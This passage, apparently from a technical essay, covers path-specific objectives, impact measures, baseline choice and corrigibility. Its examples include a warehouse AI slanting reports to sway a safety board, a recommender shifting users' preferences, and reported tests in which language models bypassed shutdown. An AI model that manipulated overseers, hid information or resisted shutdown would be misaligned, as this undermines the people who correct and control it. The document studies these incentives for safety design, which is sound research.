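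An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a return corrected for harm, which subtracts 11 for barging and leaves the ordinary agent with −1. They assume that the designers of a real system would not have this corrected figure.

The path-specific agent calculates its payoffs as if the person will stay in their current position. When the person is on the short path, that path has a payoff of 0 whether or not the agent barges first, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1. Under the stated payoffs, barging and then taking the long path would also total 1, so the objective removes the agent's reason to barge but doesn't discourage barging. Going straight to the long path is better only if delay reduces the payoff, as it presumably does with ice cream.

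A third agent has the same objective but takes a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes barges by accident. Its next calculation starts with the person in the river. The short path is worth 10 in that state, so the agent takes it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Path-specific score | Return corrected for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
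| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific with random slips | takes the long path, or the short path after an accidental push | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last row is roughly what one accidental push in twenty runs would produce. Runs with a push earn about 10, or −1 after the correction, and the rest earn 1. An agent that always refused to use the short path would take the long one even after a push. Its corrected return in those runs would be −10, and its average over all runs would be about 0.45.

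Farquhar and colleagues say that people would want this adaptability in many cases, and they seem right not to say all. An agent that has just knocked someone into a river walks past, because pulling the person out would change the delicate state and the objective gives no credit for that. Likewise, if a misprint in an honest report leads the board to loosen the limit, the system will run the fleet at the new speed and gain nothing by pointing out the misprint.

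### Prohibitions and penalties

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding the harmful action would also work in the ice cream game. But the designers would have to know beforehand to forbid barging, and they cannot list which of thousands of possible reports would mislead a board. A path-specific objective only requires them to say which part of the world is delicate. A prohibition does have the advantage of applying whatever the system's reason for acting.

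Designers could instead reward the system for keeping the overseers as they are. The 7-unit deduction for a loosened limit was similar, and it gave the system an incentive to hide a good safety record. One board in ten would loosen the limit after a plain report, and a system rewarded for preventing change would have an incentive to stop that board too.

A more refined method, an *impact measure*, penalizes the system for the difference between the overseers as they are and as they would have been under a default action, so a board that would have loosened the limit anyway adds no penalty. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) show how close this is to a path-specific objective. Both methods simulate a person's preferences under some safe action. The impact measure compares the simulated preferences with the real ones, while the path-specific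 objective computes the reward as if the simulated preferences were real.

In the warehouse, the slanted report changes the limit for half of all boards. If the penalty for a changed limit is p, slanting scores 12.6 − 0.5p and the plain report scores 10.6, so the designers must set p above 4 for the plain report to score higher. With a path-specific objective, they don't have to choose a penalty.

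A bigger problem is that the real board still affects the score, now through the penalty. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that a system with an impact penalty therefore keeps an incentive to influence people, especially to prevent them from changing. Their example is a recommender system that discourages its users from developing new interests.

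The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the penalty is 5 units for any change in the board's beliefs, and the system discovers a floor layout that yields 1 extra unit. A board that hears about the layout will revise its view of the fleet, though not the limit. Hiding the layout from the board costs the system 0.2 units. The gain or loss from each option, compared with leaving the floor alone, is:

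| Option | With the impact penalty | With the path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the layout and tell the board | −4 | +1 |
| Adopt the layout and hide it | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The system hides the layout under the penalty but tells the board about it under the path-specific objective. Ward and colleagues summarize the difference as "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence".

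Unlike path-specific objectives, however, impact measures with a large enough penalty discourage harmful influence even when it is a by-product of something else. Ward and colleagues concede that path-specific objectives do not help against feedback loops such as echo chambers. Designers could add an impact penalty to deal with those, but that would bring back some of the bad incentives.

### In what sense the agent does not intend the effect

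Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that does not *intend* to affect the delicate state. They take the term from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. The formal test fixes a variable at the value the chosen action would give it. If some alternative action would then be at least as good, the agent intended to affect that variable. When an agent has several reasons for acting, the test fixes several variables together, but no more than necessary.

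The ordinary warehouse system slants its report and scores 12.6. If the board reacted to any report as it does to a slanted one, the plain report would score 13.6, and the system would send that instead. So the system slants its report in order to affect the board.

Now suppose that a system has the path-specific objective, and that a slanted report is quicker to write and adds 1 unit instead of using one up. The path-specific scores are 11.6 for the slanted report and 10.6 for the plain one, so the system writes the slanted one. Fixing the real board's reaction changes neither score, because neither depends on it. The system slants the report to save time and does not intend to affect the board, but the board still loosens the limit with probability 0.6, as it would if the system were trying to persuade it.

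*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a human parallel. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will destroy it.

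Their paper also fixes a flaw in the earlier account, under which an agent could count as intending an outcome it could not influence. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The same condition applies to instrumental control incentives, so cutting the path rules out both the intention and the incentive.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, extends the result to a second kind of intent, which depends on whether the chosen action would still beat the alternative if the agent lost its influence over the variable. It would not for the ordinary warehouse system, because slanting without the board's reaction scores 9.6 and the plain report scores 10.6. Carey describes the task of a system with a path-specific objective as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

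Lawyers call this narrow sense of "intend" direct intent. They also recognize indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Bob would have indirect intent to destroy the car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also separate blame from intention. In their account, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although they did not intend it. A board that has acted on a slanted report could fairly complain about it even if the system did not intend to influence the board.

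Intention in this sense also depends on the agent's own model of the world, which an outsider usually cannot inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. For example, an auditor could tell the warehouse system that a national regulator has fixed the limit, and see whether the slanting stops.

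In one trial of the idea, a user told the language model GPT-4 about a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. The model urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that getting help to the user was an intended outcome. Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, but more likely the extra sentence just made the request look more dangerous.

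## Choosing the counterfactual state of the overseers

Almost any default action removes the system's incentive to win over the board. But the system also plans around the board's recorded state under that default, so the choice of default changes what happens in the warehouse.

### Slow routes or fast routes

Suppose the system has to set up the robots' routes the same week it sends its report, before the board decides. Slow routes move 10 units under a strict limit and 12 under a loose one. Fast routes move 6 units under the strict limit and 16 under the loose one. If the limit is loose with probability p, the expected outputs are 10 + 2p for slow routes and 6 + 10p for fast routes, so fast routes are better only when p is above 0.5.

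| Default action | Chance of a loose limit | Slow routes | Fast routes | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.1 | 10.2 | 7.0 | slow |
| Slanted report | 0.6 | 11.2 | 12.0 | fast |

A designer could make a slanted report the default by accident, for example by copying the reporting habits of the contractor who used to run the fleet. The system would still have no reason to slant its own report, since that would use up 1 unit without changing the recorded board. It would send a plain report but set up the fleet for a board that had read a slanted one. The real board stays strict nine times in ten, so the fleet would move 7.0 units on average instead of 10.2.

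A default therefore works best when it resembles what the system will actually do, because the recorded board then resembles the real one.

### What the baseline must not depend on

A baseline of any kind must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If the baseline in the route example depended on the report, a slanted report with fast routes would score 12.0 − 1 = 11.0, while a plain report with slow routes would score 10.2. The system would therefore slant the report again.

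Some violations are easy to miss. Suppose each score covers a year, and engineers refit their forecast of the board every quarter using the latest minutes. A slanted report in January sways the board, the April refit builds that change into the forecast, and the system's score rises for the rest of the year. To prevent this, the engineers have to keep the forecast fixed all year. The same problem arises if a reviewer picks the baseline after reading the system's proposal.

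Farquhar and colleagues say the baseline also should not depend on the policy the system is still learning, because the standard proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

### A trusted default policy

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate the board under a trusted default policy. This requires a simulator good enough to show how the board would have developed under that policy, and someone to vouch for the policy. In their tutorial slides, Carey and colleagues describe the baseline for a recommender system as the user's hypothetical preferences "under safe content", which leaves open who decides what is safe. Choosing a default policy is still easier than writing a reward for every possible report, because the designers need to find only one acceptable way of reporting.

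Doing nothing is a popular default because it seems to need no such judgement. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) points out that inaction can be disastrous for a system in continuous control of something, such as a car on a highway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a related example. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so an agent penalized only for making things worse than the default can spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the warehouse, if the board would close any site that files no report, every routing plan would score zero under a no-report default, and the system would have no basis for choosing between them.

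Researchers disagree about whether a baseline has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say that it represents what happens by default, which may be bad. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, posting as Vika, told a reader that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. That makes sense for a penalty, where the baseline only determines which effects the agent is penalized for. Under a path-specific objective, the agent plans as if the overseers were in the baseline state, so requiring a safe baseline seems to fit better.

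Chance events complicate any simulated default. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the others. Comparing its effects with an average over all cases would not distinguish the two, so the comparison has to hold the random events fixed. They do not see how to do this outside a simulator. The path-specific procedure does it by reusing the same noise terms in both runs, so it also needs a simulator.

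### A forecast of how the board changes by itself

If nobody can simulate a whole policy, designers can use a rule for how the board tends to change from its present state. Farquhar and colleagues call this a state baseline. If boards in the industry loosen a strict limit in about 2 per cent of months and rarely tighten it again, the chance that a strict limit is loose a year later is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. The limit will probably still be strict, so the system plans for slow routes.

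The forecast can only be as accurate as the designers' knowledge of how people change without the system's influence. Past data may not show this, because lobbyists or other companies' systems may already have influenced the boards it covers.

The reasons for a change in the overseers' judgement also matter. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral judgements shift as they work through a series of cases. If people have stopped weighing all the information, there is an argument for ignoring the shift. If they are still working out what they think, their later answers are the better guide, and the AI may have to wait for them. A board that grows more lenient over a year could be learning that the fleet is safe or getting tired of reading reports. A forecast of the board's judgements that fits both explanations equally well treats leniency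 caused by fatigue as normal.

The choice of baseline made little difference in the one direct comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, which used a simulated content recommender. The three baselines were a default policy of random recommendations, a forecast that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step, and preferences held fixed at their starting values. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the default policy slightly ahead, and none added more than 15 per cent to the training time. However, the simulated users changed slowly and regularly, and a rough forecast should do well under those conditions.

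### Natural preference shifts in a recommender system

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this kind of baseline in more detail. They wanted to know how users' preferences would develop "naturally", which they first defined as how they would develop if users knew about all the available content and had full control over how their preferences changed. Nobody can collect data on such users, so they substituted users who receive random recommendations, which at least prevents the recommender from steering preferences.

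Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences. Each user preferred some direction on a circle of content, and most started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 and 270 degrees made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting other users' preferences there. The researchers trained a neural network to model how preferences change, using only what users had been shown and what they had chosen in 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each. They kept another 2,500 for testing.

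They then trained recommenders either on engagement alone or on the sum of three measures: engagement according to the user's actual preferences at the time, and the same items judged by the user's initial preferences and by their natural preferences. Some recommenders optimised only one step ahead, and others maximised the total over time. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated histories for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

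| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, all three | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender that optimised only for engagement gathered its users in one region of the circle, where they happily consumed content that their natural selves would have disliked. Adding the other two measures to the objective mostly prevented this. The recommender in the last row has the higher sum, as expected, because it was maximising that sum. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than that of the long-term recommender in the second row, but only about 8 per cent lower than that of the recommender that optimised a single step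 ahead.

The learned forecast was good enough for training. A long-term recommender trained against it reached a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 in the table. The forecast was less reliable for auditing. It ranked the systems correctly but made the most manipulative one, the long-term, engagement-only recommender, look better than it was, estimating its sum at 8.91 when the true value was 6.33.

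The third measure is close to a path-specific objective, because it evaluates recommendations by the preferences users would have had under a default. But the recommender can still gain from influencing users, because the sum includes actual engagement and the items being evaluated are the ones the influenced users picked. Carey and colleagues list the paper as both an impact measure and a path-specific objective, which seems right.

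Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people change in more complicated ways. The random recommender was not neutral, because users' preferences drifted under it in the opposite direction to where the trained recommenders pushed them.

### Freezing the board

The simplest baseline is the board as it is today. The designers only need to record the board's current state, without a simulator or forecast. This works well when the board will not change much. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed something similar for recommender systems, which would learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it, and take their reward from the frozen copy.

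A frozen baseline can lead the system to choose badly when people change for their own reasons. Suppose the board loosens the limit because the robots have new brakes, but the system still plans for the strict limit. Under the strict limit, slow routes would move 10 units and fast routes 6, so the system chooses slow routes. Under the actual, loose limit, the fleet then moves 12 units when fast routes would have moved 16, a loss of a quarter of its possible output.

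How long the loss lasts depends on when the designers take the snapshot of the board. If they take a new one at each decision, the system catches up the next time it sets the routes, but if they keep using one from before deployment, it never catches up. The older snapshot's one advantage is that the system cannot have influenced it, whereas a snapshot from this morning includes any effect last month's report had on the board.

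The problem is worse when the system takes its goals, as well as its limits, from people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developers learn what Charlie approves of at the start and train the chatbot to maximise it. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Retraining does not necessarily help, because by then Charlie may ask for more of the same. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that snapshots of what people want can misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

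### What research on side effects found

Researchers who study side effects have tested baselines more than anyone else, because an impact measure penalizes an agent for departing from one.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so some agents with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent this. Agents with the two inaction baselines didn't, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

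The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. It led to unwanted behavior in another grid world, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

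The *stepwise inaction* baseline branches off later. It is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. It removed the offsetting, and the 2018 paper favoured it, but it handles delayed effects badly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Comparing forecasts of the future with and without the last action catches this case but not every case. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it again, so it leaves the door open. The paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline that runs from the start.

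That brings offsetting back, and some offsetting is useful, such as closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would keep collecting rewards. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

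A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to offset its effects on the board, because the score does not depend on the real board. This includes useful offsetting, so no choice of baseline would lead the system to point out the misprint in its own report.

Because effects can be delayed, both methods need a record of the default board that covers the whole scoring period. If a program recorded the board for one month and then let the simulated board react freely, a report that took two months to influence the board would still earn its full reward.

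Sensitive environments, where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, are also a problem for both. Lindner and colleagues note that everything an agent does in such an environment takes the world far from the baseline. A penalty strong enough to prevent harm then stops the agent from acting at all. A path-specific objective has no penalty to set, but the recorded board diverges from the real one just as quickly, and a plan for next year may be based on a board that has little in common with the one in office.

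### A better-informed board

All of these baselines preserve the board's mistakes. The designers could instead use the board as it would be if it knew all the relevant facts and had time to think them through. The ideal user in the 2022 recommender paper is one such baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a broader class, in which an AI serves one privileged version of a person, such as the person with their cognitive biases corrected.

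In the warehouse, an idealised baseline requires the designers to know what a well-informed board would decide. To know that, they must write down what the board ought to believe, and they resorted to a path-specific objective because they could not do this. The ideal state may also be one that no real person could reach.

Even a correct answer about what a fully informed board would do can lead to bad choices in the real warehouse. Suppose such a board would loosen the limit with probability 0.9. Fast routes then score 15.0 and slow ones 11.8, so the system chooses fast routes, but the real board usually leaves the limit strict. The fleet averages 7.0 units, as it did with the slanted default. If the limit were enforced by fines instead of speed governors on the robots, the system would calculate its fines under the informed board's limit and might drive faster than the real board allows,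 which could be worse than low output.

### Which version of a person counts

Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing among these options requires a value judgement. They model people whose way of evaluating outcomes can change, partly because of what an AI does. In one of their examples, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him some and gains 100 each time after that, so converting him yields a net gain from the third time onwards.

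The numbers don't determine whether the original Bob should decide, though most people would say he should. If the story were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe a child who hates the first lesson and is later glad to have had it. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

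"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives that an AI could have when people's preferences change. Each one either gives the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways in some cases or is so cautious that the AI often can do nothing. The paper puts both the 2022 recommender paper and the method of Farquhar and colleagues under "natural shifts", in which an AI serves the preferences people would have had without it.

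Carroll and colleagues object to natural shifts with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and if he became one he would hate the life. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet. An AI that serves this version of Derek therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although the real Derek is now miserable. The AI gains nothing from the change in his preferences itself, so this is not an instrumental control incentive, but Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of incentive that counts any influence every optimal policy would have. They also object that natural shifts rule out help that people might want, since a teacher or a therapist is supposed to change people more than they would have changed alone.

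A safety board is no more neutral than Derek. Before its members encounter the warehouse system, they have read the trade press, listened to vendors, and perhaps used another company's AI to summarise their incident reports. A designer who forecasts how the board would develop without the system accepts those influences and excludes only the system's. The alternatives are to freeze the board, which relies on whatever its members happened to believe on a particular day, or to idealise it, which relies on the designers' judgment instead.

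Carroll and colleagues propose one objective that does not favor any version of the person. It allows a policy only if every version, including those the AI could bring about, would like it at least as much as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no alternative could replace to the benefit of some versions without being worse for others. A similar rule for the warehouse would allow a change of routes only if the new routes did at least as well under both limits. Fast routes are worse under a strict limit and slow routes are worse under a loose one, so the system would keep its original routes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their objective often permits only inaction, as it does in Bob's case.

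### Why use a default at all

Despite these objections, designers cannot avoid choosing a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues observe that using the state in which the agent's own actions leave the overseers gives an ordinary objective. An ordinary objective therefore has a baseline too, and it is the one that rewards influencing the overseers. *Constructive Alignment* gives a related warning that a system that only satisfies the preferences people express can succeed by shaping what they come to want.

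Carroll and colleagues (2024) keep a do-nothing default in their own definitions, although they know it is hard to specify in practice, because a claim that an AI influenced someone needs a baseline for comparison. They say developers should be especially careful about influence where a default is particularly hard to define. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

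The consequences of a poor choice also depend on the use. In the warehouse, the board only sets a limit that the robots cannot exceed, so a poor default reduces output but gives the system no incentive to manipulate anyone. A poor choice matters more when the overseers' approval is itself the score, as with Charlie's chatbot, because the baseline then determines the system's goal.

Designers can also check how much a disagreement about the baseline matters before they settle it. In the warehouse, slow routes score best under every baseline that puts the chance of a loose limit below 0.5. Engineers who disagree about whether the right figure is 0.1 or 0.3 can leave the question open, but if one of them thinks it is 0.6, they have to resolve it before the system sets the routes.

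## Ignoring one's effect on a shutdown instruction

The baseline is easier to handle when the overseers can intervene only by telling the system to stop. H then has two values, "stop" and "continue", and designers can specify what the system should do under each without forecasting anyone's beliefs. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used this case as a small formal model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to fit a real AI system with a literal shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would make the system stop when told to, not try to prevent the instruction, not try to cause it, build other systems only if those also obey the instruction, and otherwise get on with its task.

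The second and third properties are hard to combine. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under some standard conditions of rational choice, an agent that cares only about outcomes will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Such an agent leaves the button alone only if it has neither preference.

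Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such arguments establish a risk of catastrophe. In the most comprehensive test Thorstad found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models bypassed the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to put shutdown above everything else cut the rate to 2 per cent even in the most resistant model, and other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour. The theoretical problem remains for a system that understands the instruction and would score better without it.

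### A payment for stopping

Suppose the warehouse board can only stop the fleet or let it run. A running fleet moves 10 units and a stopped one moves none. Slanting the report lowers the probability that the board stops the fleet from 0.4 to 0.1, but again reduces a running fleet's output by 1 unit. The expected output is 0.6 × 10 = 6 with a plain report and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 with a slanted one, so the system slants the report.

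The designers could give the system a fixed reward c whenever the board stops the fleet. The scores become 6 + 0.4c and 8.1 + 0.1c, so the plain report scores higher once c is above 7. But if the system can also send an alarming report, which uses up 1 unit and leads the board to stop the fleet with probability 0.9, that report scores 0.9 + 0.9c. This is higher than the plain report's score once c is above 10.2. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, too small a reward gives the system a reason to prevent the stop, and too large a reward gives it a reason to cause one, perhaps by deliberately doing harm until somebody presses the button.

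Any payment between 7 and 10.2 works here, but the range narrows as influence uses up fewer units. If the slanted and alarming reports each used up only 0.1 units, the payment would have to be between 9.7 and about 10.02. The right payment also changes whenever the fleet's prospects change.

*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced, solves this by recalculating the payment for every action. In the version of Soares and colleagues, U_N is the score for the normal task and U_S is a score that rewards shutting down properly. If the instruction is "stop", the system receives U_S plus a payment

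f(a) = E[U_N | continue; a] − E[U_S | stop; a]

In the warehouse, f is 10 after a plain report and 9 after a slanted one, so the reports score 10 and 9 however likely a stop is. The expected score of any action a is E[U_N | continue; a], so before the instruction arrives the system acts exactly like one that pursues only its task and is certain that nobody will stop it. Once a stop arrives, the system can no longer change f, so it maximises U_S and shuts down.

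As in the ice cream game, removing the system's reason to interfere does not give it a reason to refrain. If slanting the report didn't use up any output, the system might send either the slanted report or the unslanted one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes this point about a related method and advises designers to ensure that interfering with corrections always leaves the system worse off.

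Armstrong considered a case in which a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI that meant to defect would first take control of the detonator or the person. An AI that valued its own destruction as highly as success would have no reason to take that step, so the person could still destroy it. The method changes the AI's values but not its beliefs. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* compares this with making the AI believe that the explosion cannot happen. An AI given that false belief might work out why it has it and then try to correct it, since it would still prefer not to be blown up.

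### What the payment gets wrong

Soares and colleagues found two failures in their own proposal. In the first, the system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches, its expected score is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm, the instruction is "continue" only when the coin has landed heads, so E[U_N | continue] is 10, and the system builds the arm.

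The arm ensures that the system never sees tails and "continue" together, but the coin is as likely to land tails as before. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A warehouse system could do the same by arranging for the board to stop the fleet in every month with poor orders. A system that could not reach its own button might commit to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would stop it. If people tended to stop it after a success, it would have a reason to change those people. The compensation term makes the system indifferent to how often it is stopped, but the system still has a reason to influence which situations it is stopped in.

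The mistake is to condition on "continue" as if it were an observation. Under an intervention, do(continue), the coin stays fair and the arm adds nothing to the expected score of 5. Soares and colleagues suggested that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but did not work out the details.

The second failure concerns machines that the system builds. Suppose it needs software for its conveyor belts, and software that obeys stop instructions reduces output by 0.1 units. To discourage the alternative, the designers have written U_S so that it deducts 1,000 if the board stops the fleet and the belts keep running. But f is calculated from U_S:

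| Belt software | Score if the board says continue | Score if the board says stop |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys stop instructions | 9.9 | 0 + 9.9 = 9.9 |
| Ignores stop instructions | 10 | −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 |

The compensation cancels the whole deduction, so the system chooses the belts that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so no matter how large the deduction or how small the saving.

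Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to improve on earlier designs with an agent that meets six such requirements, including obedience in its successors, provided that three formal conditions hold and its builders take certain physical precautions. Hudson objects that the method runs into difficulty when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising the sum of any single reward over time cannot meet all five of the original requirements across a class of problems in which it can also rewire its reward. A better formula for the compensating reward would therefore not be enough to meet them all.

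### One draw for the button, another for everything else

In 2016 Jessica Taylor worked out a different rule from an idea of Chris Olah's, and published it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let d and d′ be two probability distributions over actions. In the notation used here, the rule scores d′ by

v_d(d′) = E[U(A′, H(A))], with A drawn from d and A′ drawn separately from d′

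The button responds to A, and everything else responds to A′ and the button's state. A distribution d is a solution if no other distribution d′ scores higher than d while the button responds to d.

This is the nested counterfactual from the earlier sections, with the agent's own behaviour as the default action. Farquhar and colleagues avoid baselines that depend on the policy the system is still learning, but Taylor's rule deliberately uses one so that the agent correctly estimates how often people will press the button under the policy it actually follows. The drawback is that the definition is circular, because the agent needs a policy that is the best response to the presses that same policy brings about. A standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if the agent can randomize, and Taylor notes that finding it is like solving for the equilibrium of a game.

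Without randomizing there may be no solution, as one of Taylor's examples shows. An AI can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads people to press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the AI's score is the number of clips. If somebody does, it scores 10 if it shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and 0 if it made clips. If the AI is certain to make ten clips, people will press the button, and taking that press as given, it would score more by shutting down at once. If it is certain to shut down at once, nobody will press the button, and taking that as given, it would score more by making ten clips. The only solution is to choose each of these two actions half the time. Both then have an expected score of 5 under the rule, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button. The AI's actual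 score is always 0, because it either shuts down when nobody has pressed the button or makes clips and causes a press.

### Ten steps, eight clips

Taylor's longer example has ten steps. At each step, the AI can make a clip, press or destroy the button, or shut down for good. People press the button once there are eight clips, and the AI can see when they do. If nobody presses it, the score is the number of clips. After a press, the score is the number of steps the AI spends shut down.

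Pressing or destroying the button wastes a step, because the rule ignores what the AI does to the button. That leaves plans that differ in how many clips the AI makes before it shuts down. If p is the probability that people press after the eighth clip, the main candidates score as follows:

| Plan | If nobody presses | If people press | Score under the rule | Score at p = 5/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
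| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 10p | 50/9 |
| Make eight clips, then shut down | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6p | 42/9 |
| Make ten clips, but shut down if people press | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8p | 50/9 |

The rule is consistent only at p = 5/9, where the two plans score equally. If p were lower, the AI should always aim for ten clips, but then people would be certain to press the button and p would be 1. If p were higher, the AI should always shut down at once, but then p would be 0. The AI therefore aims for ten clips with probability 5/9 and makes none with probability 4/9. Taylor's post proposed a different solution, in which the AI stops after seven clips half the time and after eight the other half, for a score of 5. Commenters noticed that aiming for ten clips and watching the button would then score 6, and worked out the mixture above.

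The AI expects a score of 50/9, or about 5.6. When it aims for ten clips, people stop it after eight and it spends two steps shut down, for a score of 2. When it shuts down at once, it scores 0 because it has no clips and nobody has pressed the button. Its actual average is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.1. The estimate of p is exactly right, but the rule treats the press as unrelated to the number of clips, although the clips cause it. An AI that made seven clips and stopped would score 7. Under the rule, the AI gets no credit for staying below the threshold, because that would be a way of influencing the button.

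Overseers might find this behaviour worse than the low score indicates, because in four out of nine runs the AI would shut down at the start for no reason they could see.

### Signs that a stop is coming

A commenter used a coin toss to illustrate a further consequence of the rule. The AI sees how the coin lands, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and any other outcome is worth nothing.

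| Plan | Real expected score | Score under Taylor's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 0 | 1.25 |

The third plan is clearly the sensible one, but the AI always makes a paperclip. The rule sets the button by intervention, which cuts the button's link to the coin, so the AI can no longer infer anything from heads about whether the button is pressed.

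Another commenter thought this was correct, because the coin matters only through the button and the designers asked the AI to ignore effects through the button. The first commenter replied that the designers had asked the AI to ignore *its own* effects. An AI that noticed people getting ready to shut it down could bring its work to a safe stop before the instruction came, without hastening or delaying the instruction.

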